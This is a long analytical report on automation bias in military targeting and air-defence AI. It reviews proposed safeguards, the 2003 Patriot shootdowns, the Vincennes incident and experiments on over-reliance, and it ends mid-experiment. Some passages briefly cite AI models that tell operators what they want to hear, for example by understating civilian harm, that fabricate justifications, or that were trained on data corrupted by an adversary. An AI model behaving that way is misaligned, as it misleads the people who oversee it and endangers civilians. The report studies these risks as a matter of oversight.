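# Countering automation bias in military AI: training, interface and process safeguards

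## What automation bias is and which safeguards have been proposed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can occur without AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because its staff found mass theft by shopkeepers easier to believe than a fault in the accounting software. Automation bias matters to armed forces because many now use AI to identify and rank targets and count on a human to catch the software's mistakes, which a human who trusts the software too much will miss.

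Much of this software is decision support, which analyses information and recommends options that a person accepts or rejects. This keeps a human in the loop, because the system cannot act until someone approves. Some air-defence weapons can also run under supervisory control, often called "human on the loop", where the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Both arrangements depend on a person noticing when the system is wrong.

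### Four different faults

In a hypothetical case, an army uses software that ranks buildings for attack, and an officer must approve each strike. The software identifies a warehouse as an ammunition store and ranks it near the top, but live drone video on the officer's second screen shows families carrying bedding through the door. If she approves the strike anyway because of its high ranking, she commits an error of commission, meaning that she acts on wrong advice from the system.

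An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the software may have an alarm for civilians near a target, but the alarm does not sound. The officer sees families there, assumes the system would have warned her if they mattered, and lets a planned strike go ahead.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. A person rejects a system's advice when it is right, or when it is more reliable than her own judgment. For example, an officer dismisses a correct alarm because there were two false alarms that morning.

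Data bias is systematic error that comes from the data engineers use to train a system or operators feed into it, such as unrepresentative or outdated records. Suppose the army's map of the district dates from before refugees arrived, so the software marks every large shed there as a military store. The drone is elsewhere, and every file the officer can open draws on the same map. She searches them all carefully for a reason to refuse, finds none and approves. She had no contrary evidence to ignore, so more vigilance would not have saved the people in the warehouse, though a recent photograph might have.

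A real incident shows how this can happen to an alert person even without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire at what proved to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the feeds might have changed the outcome. It could have done so only if the feeds did contradict each other. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues more generally that an operator under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, cannot reliably override its individual decisions.

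The sensible aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the situation at hand warrants. Distrusting machines in general is not a remedy for automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a life cycle in which people first overrate a technology and may later underrate it, once it has improved faster than its reputation. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example in which pilots should use almost no manual control. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

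### The CSET brief of November 2024

Kahn was also the lead author of the 2024 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In it, Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into three levels where someone could intervene: the user, the technical design, and the organisation that deploys the system. They illustrate each level with a case and draw a recommendation from it.

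The brief's example for the user is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that still requires the driver's attention. Drivers mostly learn what such systems can do by using them, and studies cited in the brief found misuse or misunderstanding after only a few encounters. After testing Autopilot in 2016, Tesla's president wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, which happened later that year according to the brief, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

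In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks, and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla provided no training or certification with it, only a text summary that owners could skip. By April 2024 the US road-safety regulator had opened a new investigation into the fix.

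Kahn and colleagues therefore recommend creating and maintaining qualification standards for users. They want developers and vendors to explain their systems clearly, and they say organisations and governments may need to set rules for qualification and requalification. Under such rules, a targeting officer would sit a test before her first shift and probably another after a major update.

Aviation is a useful second case because pilots already have qualifications of that sort. Airbus builds "hard" limits into its aircraft, so the computer blocks inputs that would cause structural damage or loss of control. Boeing uses "soft" limits, which warn the pilot but can be overridden. Kahn and colleagues judge that either approach works when a manufacturer applies it consistently across design, training and operations. Problems arose when Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to help prevent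 stalls and did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. US investigators found that the pilots' responses did not match what Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard.

The Airbus example is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ice led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft amid a burst of alerts that made the situation very hard to understand. Critics also worried that when automation protects pilots so thoroughly, they lose the skill to fly without it.

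Drawing on these crashes, Kahn and colleagues advise manufacturers and industry standards bodies to keep design philosophies consistent, especially in systems that will be upgraded, and to explain to existing users the reasons for any departure. For operators, this would mean that no colour, button or default changes its meaning without warning. The advice is sound, but the 737 Max is an odd illustration of automation bias, because the pilots did not properly know what MCAS did, and nothing in the brief's account suggests that they trusted it too much.

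At the organisational level, the brief compares two US air-defence systems with similar automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The Army's doctrine and training favoured the system's decisions and the Navy's favoured the crew's, yet each service has shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. The brief recommends that organisations regularly review their policies to keep pace with the technology's capabilities and their own priorities. Operators would see the changes in their standing orders, such as the rules on when they may leave a weapon in automatic mode.

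Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints, task difficulty, workload and stress can worsen or reduce automation bias, but they treat these factors as beyond their paper's scope. These conditions are routine in targeting. A writer on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who must answer for AI-derived targets "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". An operator who qualified in a quiet classroom may not perform as well under that pressure.

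The brief also relies on cases and does not test its remedies. Accidents can reveal what can go wrong, but they cannot show how often operators over-relied on a system without consequence, or whether qualified users err less. Kahn and colleagues say the efficacy of the Tesla update, the only remedy the brief describes in detail, is unclear. Their aviation case is also a reason to avoid relying too heavily on their first recommendation, since in it highly trained people made fatal mistakes.

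### Training

The proposal with the widest official backing, the training paragraph in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, is also among the vaguest. Under this paragraph of the Declaration, which the United States developed in 2023, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that this applies to commanders as well as operators, and that the Declaration covers decision support systems as well as weapons. A separate paragraph covers unintended bias in the systems themselves. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Declaration, according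 to Vergun (2023) in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. It is not binding and prescribes no training hours, syllabus or exam, so a state could endorse it without changing how its operators work.

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has been working on a draft with similar language. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, lists in three separate clauses that states should train operators and the chain of command, take measures against bias in data sets, and take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The clause on automation bias does not indicate what the measures might be.

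The bigger difficulty is the draft's scope, which is limited to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. It doesn't cover software that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval, although that officer is the person at risk of automation bias. In *Box IV* (2026), campaigners at Stop Killer Robots call for the provisions to become binding law. That will take time, if it happens at all. In November 2026, Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved agreed to keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

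Research institutes have made more specific proposals. In a later report on AI for military decision-making, CSET recommends that commanders and the armed services require operators involved in lethal operations to pass examinations for an official qualification suited to their role. Whole units would also be certified regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and test experts. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask the Pentagon to teach operators, commanders and technical staff the particular ways in which modern AI fails. These include training data that an enemy has corrupted, and models whose output matches what operators want to hear, for example by understating civilian harm.

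*Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making* (Shaw, 2026), written for the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, proposes simulator sessions in which the AI confidently labels a neutral target as hostile. Trainees who shoot without checking would fail the module, and instructors would grade trainees on how well they detect the system's errors. This is the only training proposal here that would have operators practise disagreeing with the AI. However, if the simulated AI errs far more often than the real one, the course could teach algorithm aversion.

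### Interface

The UN draft calls on states to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" but gives no detail. Shaw makes specific recommendations to India's defence ministry for the systems it buys. The screen should list the grounds for a "hostile" label, such as the object's speed, altitude and failure to answer an identification signal. It should mark ambiguous targets with a probability instead of a solid red box. During long surveillance shifts, the system should periodically make the operator check a target by eye. If a wearable sensor picks up signs of high stress, the system should give more explanation and slow the decision down.

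These ideas face two objections. First, a probability helps only someone who has time to question it. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group ARI, imagines an officer who can read the confidence score but authorises the strike because she has no time to ask what the remaining six per cent contains. Second, explanations can mislead. CSET warns that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. An explanation for a "hostile" label therefore helps only if it gives the real grounds for the label and the operator can check it against other information.

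Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest safeguards at the procurement stage. The Pentagon would require the systems it buys to produce faithful, human-readable records of their reasoning, and require suppliers to declare any limits on how far people can interpret those systems. The records would help auditors reviewing a strike at least as much as they would help the operator deciding whether to carry it out.

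Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argues in *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (C4ISRNET, 26 March 2026) that it is a design failure to give a human no function except approving a machine's actions. He cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, which halted so often with obscure error messages that operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed. They did the same during real malfunctions. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died. Dickerson offers no replacement procedure, but his example implies that systems should ask for confirmation rarely and make each request informative. If Shaw's periodic prompts come too often, operators could start responding to them out of habit too.

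### Process

The procedural proposals would change an operator's working day the most, and some would slow it considerably. In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rulebook on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support systems. They ask the Pentagon to amend it so that a specific person in the chain of command answers for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and so that operators carefully review every such target at each stage of the targeting cycle. They also explain that the pace and scale of these systems' recommendations make independent checking difficult. Without a cap on the number of targets per shift, or a minimum time for each, a review rule could add clicks without making the review more careful.

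Reviewing each recommendation also doesn't cover the options the software never recommended. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, opens with aircraft that have minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building, and the choice narrows to that building. An officer could examine it carefully and still never consider the others.

Shaw's "disconfirmation check" is a less demanding rule. Before engaging a target beyond visual range, the operator must look for one piece of evidence that contradicts the AI. This targets the habit of looking only for agreement, and it might have saved the families in the invented warehouse, who were visible on the second screen. It doesn't help when every available source relies on the same outdated map. Shaw pairs the check with legal protection for commanders who reasonably override the system and turn out to be wrong. He argues that at present a commander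 who follows the software can blame it, while one who overrides it bears the responsibility alone, so complying is safer for a commander's career.

Other proposals apply to the unit around the operator. CSET wants commanders to set when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision support system. It also wants each unit to have a Responsible AI Officer, modelled on existing safety officers, who would record system flaws and user mistakes and report them upwards. This would give operators someone nearby to tell about a near miss. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, adds mandatory human verification of lethal actions, reports after each operation on where the AI's choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Besides their use in discipline, incident records are needed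 to calibrate trust in the software, because they show how often it was wrong and how often anyone noticed.

In her 2025 essay, Kahn cautions against treating a compulsory human check as the solution. She argues that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can make accidents more likely by adding to the mental load of people already under stress. She would rather militaries use the control they have over their own people, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training.

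Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that present oversight cannot keep up with targeting at machine speed. Summers wants allied governments to redesign it and agree now, before they fully integrate these systems, on which judgments remain human. The paper draws on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local population against the force that carried it out, and no fixed rule settles whether a strike is wise. If governments reserved that judgment for people, some targets would presumably leave the officer's queue and wait for a policy adviser, even if the software assigned them high confidence.

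## Accident investigations: Patriot, Aegis and the repairs that followed

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar follows objects in the sky (called tracks), its software classifies them, and a small crew in a control station oversees the launchers. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, which the military calls fratricide.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot identifies and ranks threats but cannot launch until an operator approves. In automatic mode, a form of supervisory control, it launches unless an operator halts it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation on which these modes are adjacent. At step five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at step six the operator has a limited time to veto. The two modes differ widely in practice. John Hawley,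 an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-none, with few points where operators can influence what the software does.

One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where its users would tolerate a very high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where friendly aircraft fly among the threats. The inherited logic was "brittle" there, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

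When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode. That changed with ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and Kahn and colleagues report that official guidance made it the default by 2002. The Army's confidence rested on a doubtful record. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that Patriots had downed no more than four of 47 Scuds. Hawley also recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. He wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution with automatic mode, but it had no effect.

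### The two shootdowns

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence of events. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight profile matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, killing both airmen.

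The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could send encrypted IFF challenges, but it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the airspace. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the board thought they should have matched the known Iraqi threat. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the battery's crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

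Of the eight, only doctrine and training directly concern trust. The crew had little evidence against the software's verdict, so the case fits the definition of automation bias only loosely. Their position was closer to that of the officer in the warehouse example whose files all draw on the same outdated map. Shaw's "disconfirmation check" might not have helped, because the IFF challenge was already a search for contrary evidence and its result supported firing.

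Commanders reacted by having batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target.

In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. Patriot's newer PAC-3 missiles switch on their own seekers as they approach the target. With no ballistic missile there, they homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

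The standby rule, an improvised safeguard, helped cause the second accident because it moved the last human decision to a step that sounded like preparation. A director who knew that the next order would launch a missile would presumably have looked harder at the track. Even without the rule, though, automatic mode would have fired at the false track unless someone intervened. Kahn and colleagues' advice on consistent design fits this case better than it fits the 737 Max.

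The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This was the most restrictive safeguard of the war, and ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request approval. Hawley judged that it took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came.

### Which mode, and how often

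Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, while Hawley stresses automatic mode. Both can be right, because the mode may have differed between incidents. Hawley says explicitly that the units involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence names no mode for the Tornado shootdown, but its account of a crew that decided, launched and could have waited suggests semi-automatic. (It also says the battery was operating "autonomously", by which it means without a direct link to its battalion.) However, Hawley's description of the standby rule implies that units were already using automatic mode when the Tornado was lost. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) also gives a much shorter decision time, under ten seconds. The Army's inquiry reports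 are secret, so the mode in the Tornado shootdown remains uncertain. If the crew did have to approve the launch, human-in-the-loop control failed in the Tornado shootdown and supervisory control failed in the F/A-18 shootdown.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units. Units therefore probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very rare failure could kill someone. The risk per flight, which matters most to a pilot, was tiny. But a commander deciding how far to trust a "hostile" label needs to know how often the label is wrong when the system is about to fire, and by that measure Patriot performed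 poorly.

### What the investigators found

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that many accident analyses end once an operator has been blamed. But the Army's board also criticised the training, saying that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and that they had practised "rote drills" at the expense of judgment.

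In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory for a separate study of the human side. He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team interviewed staff, read the inquiry documents and watched crews train.

The team traced the accidents to two causes. It called the first "undisciplined automation", which meant that designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators without checking that people could do it. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks, but this information never made it into training or procedures. The second cause was misuse by the crews, who relied on the automation too much. The team was reluctant to blame the crews, because their training and commanders had taught them to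 trust the system and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

The Defense Science Board gave more weight to equipment. It found that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and that air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". It also found, in agreement with Hawley's team, that Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board wanted operators to have more control. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reproduces extracts from the Board's report in which it also asked for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

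### The repairs

The most direct technical repair was a control called Weapon Safe. After the war, some units kept putting their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. Weapon Safe has the same effect but requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Operators are unlikely to mistake consenting to an engagement for getting ready, so the control addresses the confusion that led to the F/A-18 pilot's death. It would have done little to protect the Tornado if the Patriot crew that shot it down was already in semi-automatic mode. Nor does a consent button make up for poor training, since Hawley's maxim is that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

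The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions. One version was a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser. According to Hawley, the reasoning was that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. The new centre would have to be shown to give a better picture of the airspace, and to do so in time.

Instructors also changed the training, adding incidents like those of 2003 and teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. This is close to what Shaw proposes for India. Hawley and Mares (2007) identify a limit to this approach in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*. The surprises of 2003 were samples from a larger class, so operators who have rehearsed those two errors may still miss a different one.

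Hawley's team wanted a bigger reform based on deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on hard cases with feedback from experts. The team and the Army's air-defence school ran a demonstration with soldiers from an operational unit, using prototype lessons and experienced operators as instructors. The Armed Forces Journal article calls the results positive but gives no figures. Units could afterwards acquire the training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team thought mattered most.

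*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a later training tool, a desktop course that shows a simulated air battle as a series of still radar images. Users decide what to do, choose the factors that influenced them, and see how closely their answers match the consensus of Patriot experts. The researchers tested it on 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg in one session, with training averaging two hours and 13 minutes. Average scores fell from 76 per cent in the beginner module to between 42 and 53 per cent in the three advanced ones. Because the modules got harder, these scores cannot show whether anyone learned.

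The study relied on soldiers' own ratings of their skills before and after the course, both given after it, on a scale from 0 to 7. Ratings rose significantly in six of 11 areas, such as setting work priorities, which went from 3.9 to 4.9. The rating for countering the misclassification of tracks, the error behind both shootdowns, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, but not significantly. There was no control group, and people who have just spent two hours on a course may well believe it helped. Graves and colleagues say they cannot tell whether decisions in real operations would improve.

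The background questionnaire may be more informative than the trial. More than a decade after the shootdowns, three of the 20 soldiers said their earlier training had never required them to analyse information to counter misclassified tracks, and another three said it had only occasionally. Eleven had been in their current post for six months or less. This was a small group at one base, but their short time in post fits Hawley's complaint that the Army moves people on before they become proficient.

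Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training or changed the personnel rules that cut short people's time in post. He also said that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when crews met unexpected situations they had not trained for. His 2007 report describes one such test. The Army had built the software, called PDB-6, to fix many of the problems seen in the war, yet simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent". During preparation, units completed their scheduled training events without reaching the performance goals. The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems, and soldiers' performance was a secondary concern in the test system itself.

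Hawley has a stake in this account, since he warned the Army early and then campaigned for the reforms. But others also found the training inadequate. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided, and the Armed Forces Journal article quotes the Pentagon's test director saying much the same about a later version of Patriot.

### The USS Vincennes and the Army–Navy comparison

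In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes used Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot, to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship, the Stark, the year before.

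The brief presents this as harm from a bias against automation. But people can misread a screen whether or not they trust the system behind it, so this would be algorithm aversion only if the crew had read the correct information and rejected it. By the brief's own description, they did not seem to recognise it.

Kahn and colleagues use the contrast between the Army and the Navy to argue that organisations shape automation bias. The difference in policy is well documented. The Navy, for example, assigned several sailors to identify each track and warned them that equipment could fail. It is much less clear whether that difference explains the accidents. The comparison rests on two Patriot shootdowns and one Aegis shootdown 15 years earlier. The missions also differed as much as the doctrines did, since one Patriot crew was alone on land with poor communications and the Vincennes was in a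 sea battle.

Display design is a rival explanation for the Vincennes shootdown. A crew under fire, in any service, may misread a screen that makes it hard to tell a climb from a descent. The brief does not describe what the Vincennes crew's screens showed. The Defense Science Board also counted displays among Patriot's faults.

The Navy's scepticism might not have saved the Tornado either, because the Patriot crew had only about a minute and received no IFF reply. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted in the brief, warns that IFF equipment may well be faulty, but also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

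After the Vincennes incident, the Navy spent more than ten years on research. According to Hawley and Mares, it concluded that good decisions depend on understanding the situation, that this understanding takes deep expertise, and that ships must train people to adapt and train teams as well as individuals. Hawley's team recommended nearly the same for the Army. The two services had opposite attitudes to automation but arrived at similar remedies, which suggests that expertise mattered at least as much as whether doctrine favoured the machine or the crew.

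Investigations like these show how failures combine. No one would have predicted the Tornado's loss by studying its IFF alone, because the loss also depended on missing codes, a radio relay, broad software criteria and a crew trained to fire early. But such investigations cannot establish how often operators over-rely on automation, or isolate the effect of any one repair. The Army changed its software, command arrangements and training within a few years of one another, while the Air Force's limits on firing, still in place in 2017, reduced the opportunities for error. Even a long run without accidents would not show which of these measures had worked.

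## Experiments on who over-relies on advice and what reduces it

Experiments can isolate a single cause, unlike accident investigations, because experimenters decide who receives which advice and whether it is correct. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

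Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. They then made ten identifications with some of the aircraft's features hidden, and had ten or seven seconds for each. After most first answers, they received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was correct.

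Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched their answer after receiving advice. They also scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores switched after 20 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

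However, the curve includes switches from a wrong answer to correct advice, which are good uses of the adviser rather than automation bias. A separate analysis gives the paper's interpretation some support. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

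The fall at the top of the curve is also smaller than it looks. The published coefficients give 16 per cent only for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. For the best-informed people in the sample, the coefficients imply about 19 per cent.

The curve matters for short familiarisation courses, which would be the cheapest way for a state to follow the Political Declaration's paragraph on training. Such a course might take a novice from wariness to overconfidence and no further. The survey cannot show that this would happen, because it compared people who already differed and did not train anyone. But the possibility is a good reason to end a course by testing whether trainees catch the system's errors. The qualification standards that Kahn and colleagues call for in the CSET brief would need such a test.

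### West Point cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check an answer against a visual guide.

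| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Adjusted probability of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Reported algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and an error of commission was impossible. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the same 20 and 143 errors are about 7.8 and 18.0 per cent of the trials with wrong advice. The adjusted probabilities are close to these figures because they come from a model restricted to wrong advice. The model also accounts for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI.

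The figure of about 45 per cent for algorithm aversion probably does not measure aversion. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and write that they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But their trial counts are close to what we would expect if they had kept every trial. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions gave AI advice, so there should be about 524 AI-advised trials in total. The paper reports 516. For the public, the expected total is 1,560 and the reported total is 1,592. Removing the trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer would have left far fewer.

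So the measure seems to include people who kept an answer that the advice had confirmed. By the same calculation, "aversion" occurred in about nine out of ten trials with correct advice. That would be an extraordinarily high rate of rejection, but it makes sense if many of those people were already right.

A stubborn person and a discerning one can both score low for automation bias. Cadets changed their answers less often than the public, regardless of who advised them. The published figures do not show how often cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them, so it is unclear whether they were better judges or just less willing to change their answers. This problem does not favour the cadets on wrong advice, however. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right answer, and cadets probably did so more often, which gave them more chances to be misled.

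Cadets also responded to what they read about an adviser's testing. They switched at a rate of 0.085 when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 0.046 when it was still in training. The public's rates were almost equal, at 0.117 and 0.114. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, without explanation, so the ratio is safer than the levels.)

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, because the researchers set correctness at random. The cadets were responding to the claim that it had been tested, which is sensible only when such claims are true. An operator with this habit would depend on honest test reports, and on someone revising them when the system or the battlefield changed.

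The comparison is weak evidence that training works. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The public sample came from nine countries, which the model did not adjust for, and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Background in AI, which a familiarisation course would aim to improve, had no detectable effect in the model. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference, and they want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

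The design also left out errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Experience may help less with these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones. It also describes a 1992 simulation in which an electronic checklist wrongly instructed pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

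Professional experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments and found broad agreement on this. In one of them, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. This supports Hawley's case for deeper expertise in Patriot crews, although even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of these mammograms.

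### Deciding before seeing the advice

In both aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Targeting software that ranks buildings and waits for approval gives its advice first, so its operators may be easier to mislead than the participants were.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgment. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was right about the first two and wrong about the last. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The other group gave their verdict before seeing the assessment.

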